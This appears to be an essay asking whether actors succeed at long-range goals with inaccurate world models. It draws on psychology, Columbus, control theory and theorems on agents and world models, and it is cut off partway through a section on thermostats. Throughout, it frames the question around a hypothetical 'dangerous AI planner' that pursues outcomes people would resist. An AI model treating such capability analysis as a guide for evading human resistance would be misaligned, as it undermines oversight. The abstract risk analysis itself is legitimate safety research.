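# Long-range success with inaccurate mental models, and what it implies for AI planners

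## What counts as an inaccurate model and a long-range success

People sometimes reach distant, ambitious goals while badly wrong about the world they are acting in. In 1492 Christopher Columbus sailed west from the Canary Islands believing that Japan lay about 2,400 nautical miles away. Netchev's *Map of the World According to Christopher Columbus, c. 1490* gives the real distance as about 10,600. LibreTexts' *Columbus Again* notes that his small ships could never have crossed that much water. But a continent that neither he nor his critics knew about lay in the way, and the voyage made him famous.

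Psychologists, management scholars and historians have all studied milder versions of this. The subject also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). One reason to doubt that an AI system could carry out a long and harmful plan is that it would seem to require a far better model of the world than the system has. If people carry out long plans with poor models, that reason may be weaker than it looks. The human successes may also have come from luck, or from some aid that an AI system would lack. The answer depends heavily on how we define "model", "wrong" and "success".

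### Mental models and world models

The modern idea of a mental model goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model before acting. In his account, a person translates an outside event into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into events, as an engineer does when working out on paper whether a bridge will bear a train.

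Craik did not require a model to look like what it represents. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations so that its output follows the level of the tide. He wrote that such a device works like its object only in the aspects under consideration and must break down somewhere because it is a different thing, which implies that every model is wrong about something.

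Four decades later, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman described how people used calculators, text editors, digital watches and aircraft. Their mental models were usually technically inaccurate, with gaps and quirks, but good enough to get a workable result. Norman distinguished the user's mental model from the conceptual model, which a teacher or engineer designs to be accurate, consistent and complete. Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, calls the mental model fuzzy, incomplete and liable to change during a single conversation, in a passage quoted in *Mental Models Concepts*. A mental model, then, is a person's or group's working beliefs about how some part of the world behaves and how their own actions will affect it.

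An artificial agent's world model is likewise whatever lets it predict the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, defined it in nearly those terms. According to a theorem from Google DeepMind, sufficiently general agents must contain one. However, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It distinguishes researchers who want one mainly for understanding the present situation from those who want one mainly for forecasting. The broad definition has the advantage of including a bundle of habits that predicts well, even if nobody could find a readable map of its surroundings inside the agent.

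When an agent takes action a in state s, the next state s′ follows with probability P\*(s′ | s, a). The agent's model is its estimate of that probability, P̂(s′ | s, a). Fidelity is how closely the model's predictions match what happens, so it is high when P̂ is close to P\*.

P̂ can be accurate for some state-action pairs and badly wrong for others. A model is globally accurate if it is right throughout the domain, and locally accurate if it is right about the steps a given plan depends on. For example, a commuter who is wrong about most of the streets in her city can still be right about the eight between home and work.

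### Long-range goals and success

A long-range goal is one that an actor can reach only through many dependent steps, most of which have results that nobody can foresee at the start. Founding a company is a long-range goal in this sense, but waiting thirty years for a savings bond to mature is not, because that plan has only one step.

Feedback means observing the result of an action in time to correct the next one. A cook can taste soup while salting it, but has to wait until bread is baked to find out whether the dough had enough salt. Feedback matters when interpreting almost any success, because an actor with a poor model and quick feedback may do as well as one with a good model and no feedback.

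Whether an actor succeeded depends on the standard used. By the historian Nicolás Wey-Gómez's account, as Caltech reports it, Columbus found none of the spices he was after and very little gold, and never admitted that he had not reached the Far East, so he failed at the goal he set out with. A strict standard counts only goals that the actor named beforehand and reached largely through his own actions. A loose one counts any outcome that he would have been glad of or that later generations find impressive. Many more outcomes qualify under the loose standard, since vigorous action nearly always produces something. The strict standard suits the question of what planning requires, but it is less clearly the right one for assessing danger, because a plan that misses its target can still do a great deal of harm.

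### Ways of being wrong

Inaccuracy comes in several kinds, and there is no reason to expect them all to do the same damage.

- A model can be incomplete: it leaves things out, though what it contains is right. Someone drives for forty years without knowing what a gearbox does.
- It can be wrong in size, with the right things connected in the right way and the amounts off. A shopper allows twenty minutes for an errand that takes an hour.
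- It can be wrong in direction. A beginner in a small boat pushes the tiller left in order to go left, and the boat turns right.
- It can be wrong in its explanation but right in its predictions. Someone who thinks the sun travels round the earth still knows when and where it will rise.
- It can be incoherent, so that its predictions contradict one another from case to case. A man expects the drive to the airport to take forty minutes when he is catching his own flight and seventy when a neighbour asks for a lift.

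A mental model can get magnitudes wrong and still be usable. Byrne asked 30 residents of Cambridge to draw the junctions of roads in their town. The real angles were either 60–70° or 110–120°, but people drew nearly all of them close to 90°. Byrne suggests that they store a network of routes they know they can travel, without true distances or bearings. Such a map is probably good enough for getting to the shops, though it would be useless for surveying.

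Incoherence is different from falsehood, though the two are easy to confuse. If a watch is always ten minutes fast, its owner can still catch every train once he knows the offset. No fixed correction works for a watch whose error keeps changing, even though it is sometimes exactly right.

One model can also contain several kinds of error. An ordinary household thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it, and the furnace runs at a constant rate in between. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans instead believed that the dial works like the tap on a gas burner, so that a higher setting makes the heat come faster. This is a naive theory, an untaught everyday explanation that is wrong by engineering standards (Kempton calls it a "folk theory").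 Its explanation is false, and so is its prediction that a higher setting warms a cold house sooner, but its prediction that a higher setting ends in a warmer house is true. Judging whether a person's model is accurate therefore often requires specifying which prediction is at issue.

### What people say and what they do

Most evidence about people's mental models consists of what they said or wrote. Their practical knowledge (knowing what to do and what will follow, even if they can't explain why) may be better or worse than the theory they stated.

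Kempton's interviews show that the model a person reports can depend on how the question is asked. One informant, whom Kempton calls Bill, said that he could not describe technically how a thermostat works. When asked how it worked in relation to what he did with it, Bill at once gave a fluent account, comparing the dial to a car's gas pedal. According to a report by the US National Academies, several mental models can coexist in one person, and routine skilled work may draw on a different model from the one used to solve a problem when something goes wrong. Norman (1988), in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, holds that users need not understand a device's underlying physics as long as they understand how the controls relate to what it does.

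Norman's calculator users show a gap in the other direction, between sound beliefs and odd behaviour. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on machines that needed no clearing, and some conceded that the extra keystrokes were superstition. The habit would make a poor theory of the machine, but it is a rather good policy because it takes almost no effort, works on every calculator and spares users from remembering which one they are holding.

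People's actions are also an unreliable guide to their beliefs. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes avoided one because the waste felt sinful to him. On those days he set the thermostat just as a person with the correct theory would. Kempton also had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 townhouses in New Jersey. In one house, somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever the household was awake. He attributed this to the gas-burner theory, but acknowledged in a footnote that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern.

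The need for backers gives ambitious people another reason to misstate their beliefs. According to LibreTexts, Columbus may have fudged his figures to justify the voyage, and founders and generals face the same temptation. The record may therefore make them look more deluded than they were. AI systems can show a similar gap between what they state and what they do. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus describes ChatGPT correctly explaining that a chess queen cannot jump over a knight, but making that move in an actual game.

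If someone recites a false theory but acts on sound practical knowledge, the model guiding their actions is accurate where it matters, so we learn little from the case about succeeding with an inaccurate model.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim under test is that a dangerous AI planner "needs an accurate model of the world." A dangerous AI planner is an AI system that pursues, through a long series of steps, an outcome that people would resist if they saw it coming. The claim could mean any of the following.

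- Version A: it needs a model that is accurate throughout. P̂ must be close to P\* across the whole domain in which it acts.
- Version B: it needs accuracy only at the bottleneck steps of its plan.
- Version C: it needs at least a coherent model, true or not. The model must give compatible answers to the same question however the question comes up.

A bottleneck step is one that every workable route to the goal includes, so an error there makes the plan fail. For example, a traveller who is wrong about her passport's expiry date misses her trip, whereas a mistake about a museum's opening hours only wastes an afternoon.

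A view close to B is already common among people who build these systems. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sets the goal as a "sufficiently faithful" simulator of whatever bears on the agent's decisions, and rejects exhaustive reproduction of the world. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) measures a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables, and calls for accuracy in "decision-critical regions". Philosophers of science have a parallel view of scientific models. Pesonen observes in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* that these models often distort their targets so much that they are literally false as descriptions, yet remain adequate for their purpose. These views all concern what makes a model useful, however, while B is a claim about the minimum a planner needs.

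Version C is close to Marcus's position. He accepts that world models leave things out, but he wants them to be stable and trustworthy, which is a stronger requirement than coherence. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that humans do not meet this standard either, because they have messy patterns of thought that approximate a proper world model when working well. If that is right, C may be false of people as well as machines.

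A model that satisfies version A also satisfies B and nearly satisfies C, because predictions that all match the one real world cannot conflict by much. B and C are independent of each other. A planner could be right about every bottleneck and contradict itself about everything else, or hold a consistent picture that is false at the one step that matters. Refuting A therefore does not refute B or C.

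"Needs" also has two readings. If it means strict necessity, one well-established counterexample refutes the claim. If it means that success without an accurate model is very unlikely, one lucky voyage hardly matters, and the relevant evidence is how often planners succeed without one. Evidence that accuracy helps does not settle the claim on either reading.

### What each kind of evidence could show

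We can use theory to work out how much worse a plan becomes as P̂ diverges from P\*, and whether errors far from the plan's path affect its performance at all. One valid construction in which an agent with a globally wrong model plans well would refute strict A, but it would not establish how often real problems have that structure.

Laboratory experiments are the best place to study C because the experimenter knows how the system really works and can ask the same person the same question in two different forms. Researchers already have a dispute of this kind over everyday ideas about motion. The psychologist Michael McCloskey took these ideas to form a single false theory resembling medieval physics, while Andrea diSessa took them to be a loose collection of fragments. But laboratory tasks are usually short, so success in one is rarely long-range in the sense needed here.

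Evidence about long-range goals has to come from case histories, which have a selection effect because successes are recorded more often than failures. A well-documented case can still count against strict A. It is much weaker evidence against B because, in hindsight, whatever a successful leader knew tends to look like the bottleneck, which makes B impossible to refute. The bottlenecks have to be identified from the structure of the problem, ideally as people could have seen it beforehand, and failures have to be examined in the same way as successes.

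Surveys and statistics supply the missing rates. If managers with accurate beliefs about their firms and markets did barely better than other managers, that would be evidence against the looser reading of A. But questionnaires mostly record stated beliefs across a broad domain, so a weak relation between accuracy and performance would be compatible with B.

All the human evidence is also limited because it concerns human planners. It can be used against a claim about AI only if whatever made up for the people's errors is also available to the AI system. Tests of AI agents avoid that step. They also let researchers deliberately introduce errors into an agent's model, at a bottleneck or away from one, and see whether the plan still succeeds, which no historian can do. However, most of the test tasks are confined and artificial, and a result about one year's systems may not hold for the next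 year's.

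## Theory: how accurate a model must be for good action

A small calculation shows how far feedback can make up for a poor model.

### Acting, looking and correcting

Let x be a car's distance, in centimetres, from the centre of its lane. The driver wants x to be 0. Steering by an amount u changes x by b·u, but she does not know b and has to work from an estimate, b̂. She therefore picks u = −x/b̂, which would remove the whole error at once if the estimate were right. What actually remains is

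x + b·u = (1 − b/b̂)·x

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − b/b̂, so the error shrinks only if b/b̂ lies between 0 and 2. If she begins 100 centimetres off centre, this is where she ends up:

| Her estimate of her own effect | Factor per step | x after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| exactly right | 0 | 0 |
| twice the real effect | 0.5 | 3 |
| ten times the real effect | 0.9 | 59 |
| two-thirds of the real effect | −0.5 | −3 |
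| half the real effect | −1 | −100 |
| a third of the real effect | −2 | −3,200 |
| right size, wrong sign | 2 | 3,200 |

A driver who overestimates the effect of her steering tenfold corrects too little at each step, but she still cuts her distance from the centre to 1% of what it was in about 44 steps. If she underestimates the effect threefold, she oversteers, and each step leaves her twice as far from the centre, on the other side. Her distance also doubles with each step if she has the size of the effect exactly right but the direction wrong. Misjudging the size therefore only slows her down if she errs on the side of caution and has the direction right.

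The example understates what feedback can do, because she uses it only to correct her position and never to revise b̂. If she divided the first change in x by the u that produced it, she would know b exactly, including its sign, and could finish on her next move.

The task is otherwise very easy. The driver can try as often as she likes, she sees each result before acting again, no mistake is final, and nobody is working against her. Suppose instead there is a ditch 50 centimetres to the left of centre. A driver with b/b̂ = 1.6 would land in it on her first move, which would take her to −60, although without the ditch she would have been within a centimetre of the centre after ten steps.

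Late feedback also narrows the margin for error. If the driver sees x one step late and doesn't allow for the delay, she settles down only if b/b̂ is between 0 and 1. With a perfect estimate of b she swings from side to side forever, but if she overestimates b fourfold she settles down.

If a crosswind also pushes the car 5 centimetres sideways at every step, the driver with the right estimate ends up 5 centimetres off centre, and the one who overestimates the effect of her steering tenfold ends up 50 centimetres off. The crosswind pushes the same way each time, but an opponent could do more harm by waiting to push until the car was next to the ditch.

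### Plans that allow no correction

Without feedback, an agent must base each prediction on the previous one. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error), gives an upper bound on the error that can build up over such a chain of predictions.

If, for every state and action, a model misjudges the probability of any set of next states by at most ε, then its estimate of a T-step plan's chance of success is wrong by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is never more than Tε. The proof compares a run of the plan in the world with a run in the model from the same start. The random draws can be paired so that two runs that have matched so far diverge at the next step with probability at most ε. The runs therefore match for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, and one can succeed where the other fails only if they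 diverge.

With ε = 0.01, the estimate can be off by about 0.10 over ten steps and by 0.63 over a hundred. Limiting the possible error to 0.10 over a hundred steps requires an ε of about 0.001. If the plan earns points at every step, the possible error in the total grows roughly with T², because an early divergence can make the estimate wrong at every later step. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *General agents contain world models* that errors compound, so longer sequences of sub-goals need a more accurate model.

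These are worst cases, and they do not require the model to be accurate everywhere. The argument uses only the errors at the states and actions that the plan passes through. An agent that picks the plan with the best predicted chance of success can lose by overrating that plan and by underrating the one it should have picked. Its total loss is at most the sum of those two errors. Errors about other plans do no harm unless they lead the agent to pick one of those plans.

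That last condition matters a good deal, because a planner tends to choose plans whose chances it has overestimated. Suppose an agent compares twenty plans, each with a real 50% chance of success, and its estimates are off by random amounts of up to ten percentage points either way. The plan that looks best will have an estimated chance of about 59% on average. Similarly, a hiker's map can leave out whole valleys without hurting her, but if it shows a bridge that isn't there, she may well choose her route because of the bridge.

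Occasional feedback helps here too. An agent that can check its position and replan every ten steps relies mostly on ten-step predictions, even if the goal is a hundred steps away. This works only if the agent can tell at each check whether it is getting closer to the goal, and has done nothing irreversible since the last check.

### Wrong models that lead to the right choice

The simulation lemma gives conditions under which a model is good enough, but a model that doesn't meet them can still lead to good choices. Suppose one sales call in ten brings in £500 and the rest bring in nothing, but the salesman thinks every call brings in £50. He is wrong about the result of every call, but his average is right, so he will correctly prefer making a call to spending the same time on clerical work worth £40.

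Grimm and colleagues (2020) gave the name "value equivalence" to a relation of this kind. A value function v assigns a number to each state, standing for how good it is to be there. Leaving immediate rewards aside, a model is value equivalent to the real world, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if it yields the same expected value for the next state:

Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)·v(s′) = Σ P\*(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

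where the sums run over all next states s′ and the actions are those that the policies take. A model can meet this condition with entirely false probabilities.

However, the salesman's model is safe only for some purposes. If he needs £50 by tonight and has time for one call, his model treats the call as certain to succeed, when his real chance is one in ten. As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the world, until only the true one does. This is because the expected value of a function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others is the probability of that state, so a model that matches the expected value of every such function must get every probability right.

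How inaccurate an agent's model can be therefore depends on how many different tasks the agent must be able to do. Two theorems are attempts to reason in the other direction and infer a model from competence alone.

### The good regulator theorem

The older theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator acting on a system subject to repeated outside disturbances. The regulator and the system together determine the outcome. In one example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The regulator is the activity in his brain, and the system is everything else that affects the shot, including the bird and the gun.

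Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes vary more. Their theorem is that the simplest regulator that keeps this entropy as low as possible follows a fixed mapping from the system's states to its own responses. They count such a regulator as a model of the system because its responses correspond to the system's states through that mapping.

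To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep just one response per state without doing worse.

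Conant and Ashby considered feedback but thought it inferior, because a regulator that waits for an error before correcting it can never remove all the variation in the outcomes. In their example, a cow stands in a stream of ice-cold air, and her blood temperature rises without falling first because sensors in her skin detect the cold before it reaches her blood. The driver in the crosswind has no such early warning. Even with a perfect estimate of b, she stays 5 centimetres off centre because she corrects each push only after it has moved her. To do better, she would have to anticipate the gusts, which requires some model of the wind.

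The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby show only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, and the rest is interpretation. The policy could even take the same action in every state. A doorstop that holds a door open in any wind would then count as a model of the wind. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good. If the only outcomes are hit and miss, a hunter who misses every bird scores as well as one who hits every bird.

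Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they regarded these as needlessly complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) repairs the theorem so that every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial and is part of how an observer can choose to interpret the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the original theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper. These critics argue that the 1970 theorem does not settle whether good control requires a model, and they seem to be right. None of them claims that good control is possible in general without one.

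### What broad competence implies

Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that agents need an internal representation of the world if they can achieve a wide enough range of long goals. For such agents, this rules out Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perceiving and acting in a loop without any internal representation.

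The world in the theorem has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities P\*(s′ | s, a) that never change. Any state can be reached from any other by some sequence of actions. The agent sees the current state in full and never randomises its actions.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and it may have a choice between several such sequences. The goal depth n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of prescribed actions or find an engineer.

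The agent can be far from perfect, but for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate, but it measures failure relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 20% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 needs to succeed only 10% of the time.

From the choices of such an agent, an outsider can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

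|P̂ − P\*| ≤ √( 2P\*(1 − P\*) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P\* = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.14 at n = 51 and about 0.045 at n = 501. At n = 5 the bound is 0.5, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than that. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9 and n = 501, the bound is still 0.1.

To extract the estimate, the outsider gives the agent either-or goals and watches its first move. Take one transition, from state s to state s′ under action a, and suppose that the agent will try it m times. (This corresponds to a goal depth of 2m + 1.) It can succeed in either of two ways:

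- take action a first, and then have the transition occur at most k times in the m tries
- take a different action b first, and then have it occur more than k times

The first action commits the agent to a target, either more than k successes (action b) or at most k (action a). The first target is easier when k is small but gets harder as k rises, so an optimal agent switches from b to a at the median number of successes, which is close to m·P\*.

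For example, if P\* is 0.7 and there are ten tries, the chance of at most six successes is about 35% and the chance of at most seven is about 62%. The optimal agent therefore switches at k = 7, which gives the correct estimate of 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative as long as its chance is at least half that of the better one, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. The proof uses only n such goals, so the agent need not be competent at every goal of depth n.

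The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P\* is 0.01 and δ is 0.5, the bound is about 0.028 at n = 51, nearly three times the probability. An agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred disaster as impossible and still meet the condition. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a finite goal depth or a failure rate above zero may not need to learn some unlikely transitions.

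A second theorem shows that an agent can choose perfectly without knowing how likely its actions are to work, if the goal state has to come immediately after the first action. The agent only needs to know which action is best. If all the actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so its choices can't be used to infer the probabilities. The driver in the first example reaches her destination in this way, by making a series of one-step corrections. The same method would work for any long-range goal that broke down into steps whose progress she could see, provided that no step led to a dead end. It may not work for goals that require an actor to get further away before getting closer.

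Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, it fell only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.155. Deeper goals seem to have revealed these agents' own mistaken model more clearly, but the model itself was no more accurate. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but extraction still worked fairly well on average.

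The agents in this experiment already planned with a learned model, which the extraction procedure could not access. The experiment therefore fairly tests whether one can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, but it gives no evidence on whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two restrictions by allowing agents to randomise and to see only part of their world. For agents that randomise, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent facing an either-or goal can pick its first action by tossing a coin, then do its best, and always do at least half as well as the best agent while knowing nothing about the transition in question. The figures given above for δ = 0.5 therefore hold only for agents that never randomise. With δ = 0.25, P\* = 0.5 and a depth of 501,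 Cifuentes's bound is about 0.054, against 0.037 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each offering a choice between two sequences, are enough to recover the model.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. *General agents need world models*, a poster on the same work by Richens, Abel and colleagues, says that capability cannot exceed the ability to understand and simulate the world. The theorem does not establish version A of the claim under test, that a dangerous planner needs a model that is accurate throughout, although it sounds similar. It shows that an agent needs such a model if it is competent throughout, and a planner with one aim need not be.

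Cifuentes illustrates his definitions with a toy world of five positions in a row, in which each move left or right works with some fixed probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An agent whose only goal is to reach the right-hand end is certain to get there eventually if it always moves right, as long as the chance that a move works is above zero. The chance in its model could be 1% or 99%. The policy is optimal, so δ is zero, but its success provides almost no information about the probabilities.

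This case is enough to refute version A as a claim of strict necessity, but it is an easy one, because the goal has no deadline and a failed move carries no penalty. Real long-range goals usually require an actor to handle many situations that nobody could list at the start, which looks more like competence across a family of goals. But that family covers only the situations that might arise on the way, so the theorem would give at most a reason to expect the model to be accurate about those.

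The procedure recovers the model only from the agent's choices, not from what it says. An informant like Kempton's Bill, who had a mistaken theory of the thermostat, could count as having an accurate model if he chose well across enough goals. So a successful person with a false stated theory is not a counterexample to the theorem. The proof also does not establish that the agent consults the recovered model when it plans. Richens and colleagues say this explicitly and decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

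The paper describes a variation in which an agent is close to optimal by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model with the same bound on the error, even if the model is consistently wrong. This fits the earlier distinction between false models and incoherent ones, but it doesn't establish version C (that a planner needs at least a coherent model), because the variation assumes coherence.

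The theorem also assumes an environment that is easier than the real world. Every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent, and the probabilities never change, so no opponent can adapt to the agent's habits. Richens and colleagues expect their constraints to be even stronger in more realistic environments. That is a plausible but unproven claim about agents that have to be good at many things.

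### Accuracy one step at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that realistic agents can meet the theorem's bound for very long goals. They consider agents whose choices are fully determined by the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal on even one goal, then for every δ below 1 there is a deeper goal on which it violates the bound.

That goal requires the agent to complete a task many times, returning to the start between rounds, where the task is one on which it does slightly worse than the best possible agent. If its chance of success in each round is just under 95% of the best agent's, its chance of completing fourteen rounds is less than half of the best agent's, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. Failing one round means failing the whole goal, which is the opposite of the driver's situation. Most real goals probably lie somewhere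 between the two.

Lu and colleagues conclude that guarantees should apply to particular transitions. For a chosen transition, they build goals on which the best possible chance of success depends on that one probability and on nothing else in the world. The agent has to choose between making the transition occur exactly r times in n tries and making it occur exactly r + 1 times. If its choices for every r are consistent with the true probability, allowing for a failure rate δ below 0.5, the transition counts as certified. The error in the probability recovered from the agent's behaviour is then at most

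1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + (δ/(1 − 2δ))·P\*(1 − P\*)

For a reliable agent, this is a big improvement. In a 20-state world with a key to pick up and a door to open, the new bound at n = 100 was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the bound from Richens and colleagues. For less reliable agents, the advantage disappears. With δ = 0.2 and P\* = 0.5, the second term alone stays at about 0.083 however deep the goals become, while the older bound keeps shrinking towards zero.

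Certification also has a practical drawback. The auditor must already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator or logged data, and so can only test an agent's understanding of steps the auditor already understands. Observing behaviour alone is not enough to replace this knowledge. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would have been competent.

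Their last experiment comes closest in this literature to directly comparing versions A and B. They trained agents by random walks and assigned a uniform guess to every transition an agent had never tried, so its model was good in some places and poor in others. In a maze of 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent then used its faulty model to plan the shortest route. It consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal path, but when asked to write on the paper, it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops.

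The success with the key and the door counts against version A, because the agent's map was wrong over much of the maze. The failure with the pen and paper fits version B, in which accuracy matters only at the bottleneck steps, but it is weaker evidence. A transition could fail certification because of bad planning as well as a bad model, so Lu and colleagues make no claim about the cause. They also chose where to put the objects, so the experiment doesn't show how often the bottlenecks of a real plan fall where the planner's model is good.

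## Experiments on everyday theories of how things work

The agents in Lu and colleagues' maze had faulty maps because they had never explored much of it. People are often wrong even about things they have used since childhood, such as balls, bicycles and thermostats, but still use them competently.

### False theories of motion

In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked them to draw the path each ball would take once nothing was forcing it to curve. The right answer is always a straight line. Fifteen of the students had never studied physics, 22 had taken one high-school course and 10 had taken at least one college course. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a ball leaving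 a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball that had been whirled on a string.

In interviews, some students said that the tube or string gives the ball a curving "momentum", which gradually fades. McCloskey and his colleagues compared this to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it moving until the force runs out. The theory is false, but it makes many correct predictions where there is friction, such as that a box shoved across the floor will slow down and stop.

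In *Naive Theories of Motion*, McCloskey (1983) argued that people build well-developed theories of this kind from experience. Students also tended to reinterpret their physics lessons to fit what they already believed. But at least 18% of the students must have given different kinds of answer for the two tubes, since 51% drew a curved path for the spiral and only 33% did for the C. A single theory could explain this if students believed that more turns of the tube give the ball more curve, but they may equally have judged each picture by how it looked. Hubbard (2022) describes researchers who treat impetus as a heuristic (a rule of thumb for making judgments), whereas McCloskey saw it as an implicit theory of physics.

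The error may also be less common than the early work suggested. In 2022 Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues published answers from introductory physics students at six US universities: 644 to a question about a tossed coin, 214 about curved tubes and 429 about a pendulum. Drawings that implied an impetus were consistently rarer than in previous studies, and their frequency varied between samples. These students had all covered forces in class, which could explain part of the difference from the 1980 figures.

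How the experimenter presents the problem matters too. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) had people choose the natural path out of a curved tube from still or moving pictures. Adults did better when they saw the motion. Accuracy does not rise steadily with age. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) found that preschoolers and kindergartners drew the path as well as college students did, while school-age children did worse than either.

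Seeing the motion doesn't always help, though. In five experiments on throwing, Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of their participants believed a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand. People made the same mistake when they watched animations of a ball thrown at a shallow angle, and they accepted some very strange flight paths as natural. Most of them had presumably thrown balls for years. A thrower doesn't need to know how the ball's speed changes in the air, because she has seen where thousands of her own throws landed.

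### Knowing how to use a thing and knowing how it works

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied whether people know how little they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as zips and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

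People claimed to understand things better before they tried to explain them than afterwards, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so people seem to judge what they can do more accurately than what they can explain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. For example, someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

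These ratings measure confidence, and a person can lose confidence in a fairly good explanation. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson (2006) therefore tested what people actually knew about bicycles and found frequent, serious mistakes. Some believed that the chain goes round the front wheel as well as the back one, which would stop the rider from steering. Her volunteers came from university open days and cycling clubs. Bicycle experts made fewer errors but still made some. People who had a real bicycle in front of them during the test also made errors.

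In an article for general readers, also called *The Science of Cycology*, Lawson reports on more than 200 students and parents at the open days. Over 96% had learned to ride as children, but only about 14% still cycled once a month or more, so the group is a better sample of people who can ride than of regular cyclists.

A cyclist who is wrong about where the chain goes can still ride safely because the manufacturer has put it in the right place, and her riding doesn't depend on her belief. If the chain came off, she would need to know where it goes, but she could probably work that out from the sprockets. Lawson mentions Kevin O'Regan's suggestion that people use the world as an "outside memory" and so avoid storing what they can look up by moving their eyes. People made errors with a bicycle in plain view, which suggests that this memory is only useful to someone who consults it with a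 particular question in mind. Even a perfect drawing would leave most of the mechanism unexplained, since scientists only partly understand how a bicycle behaves, according to NPR Illinois (2015).

### The thermostat as a tap

Unlike the people in the bicycle study, Kempton's thermostat users act on their belief about how the device works. They think the dial works like the knob on a gas burner, a belief Kempton called the "valve theory".

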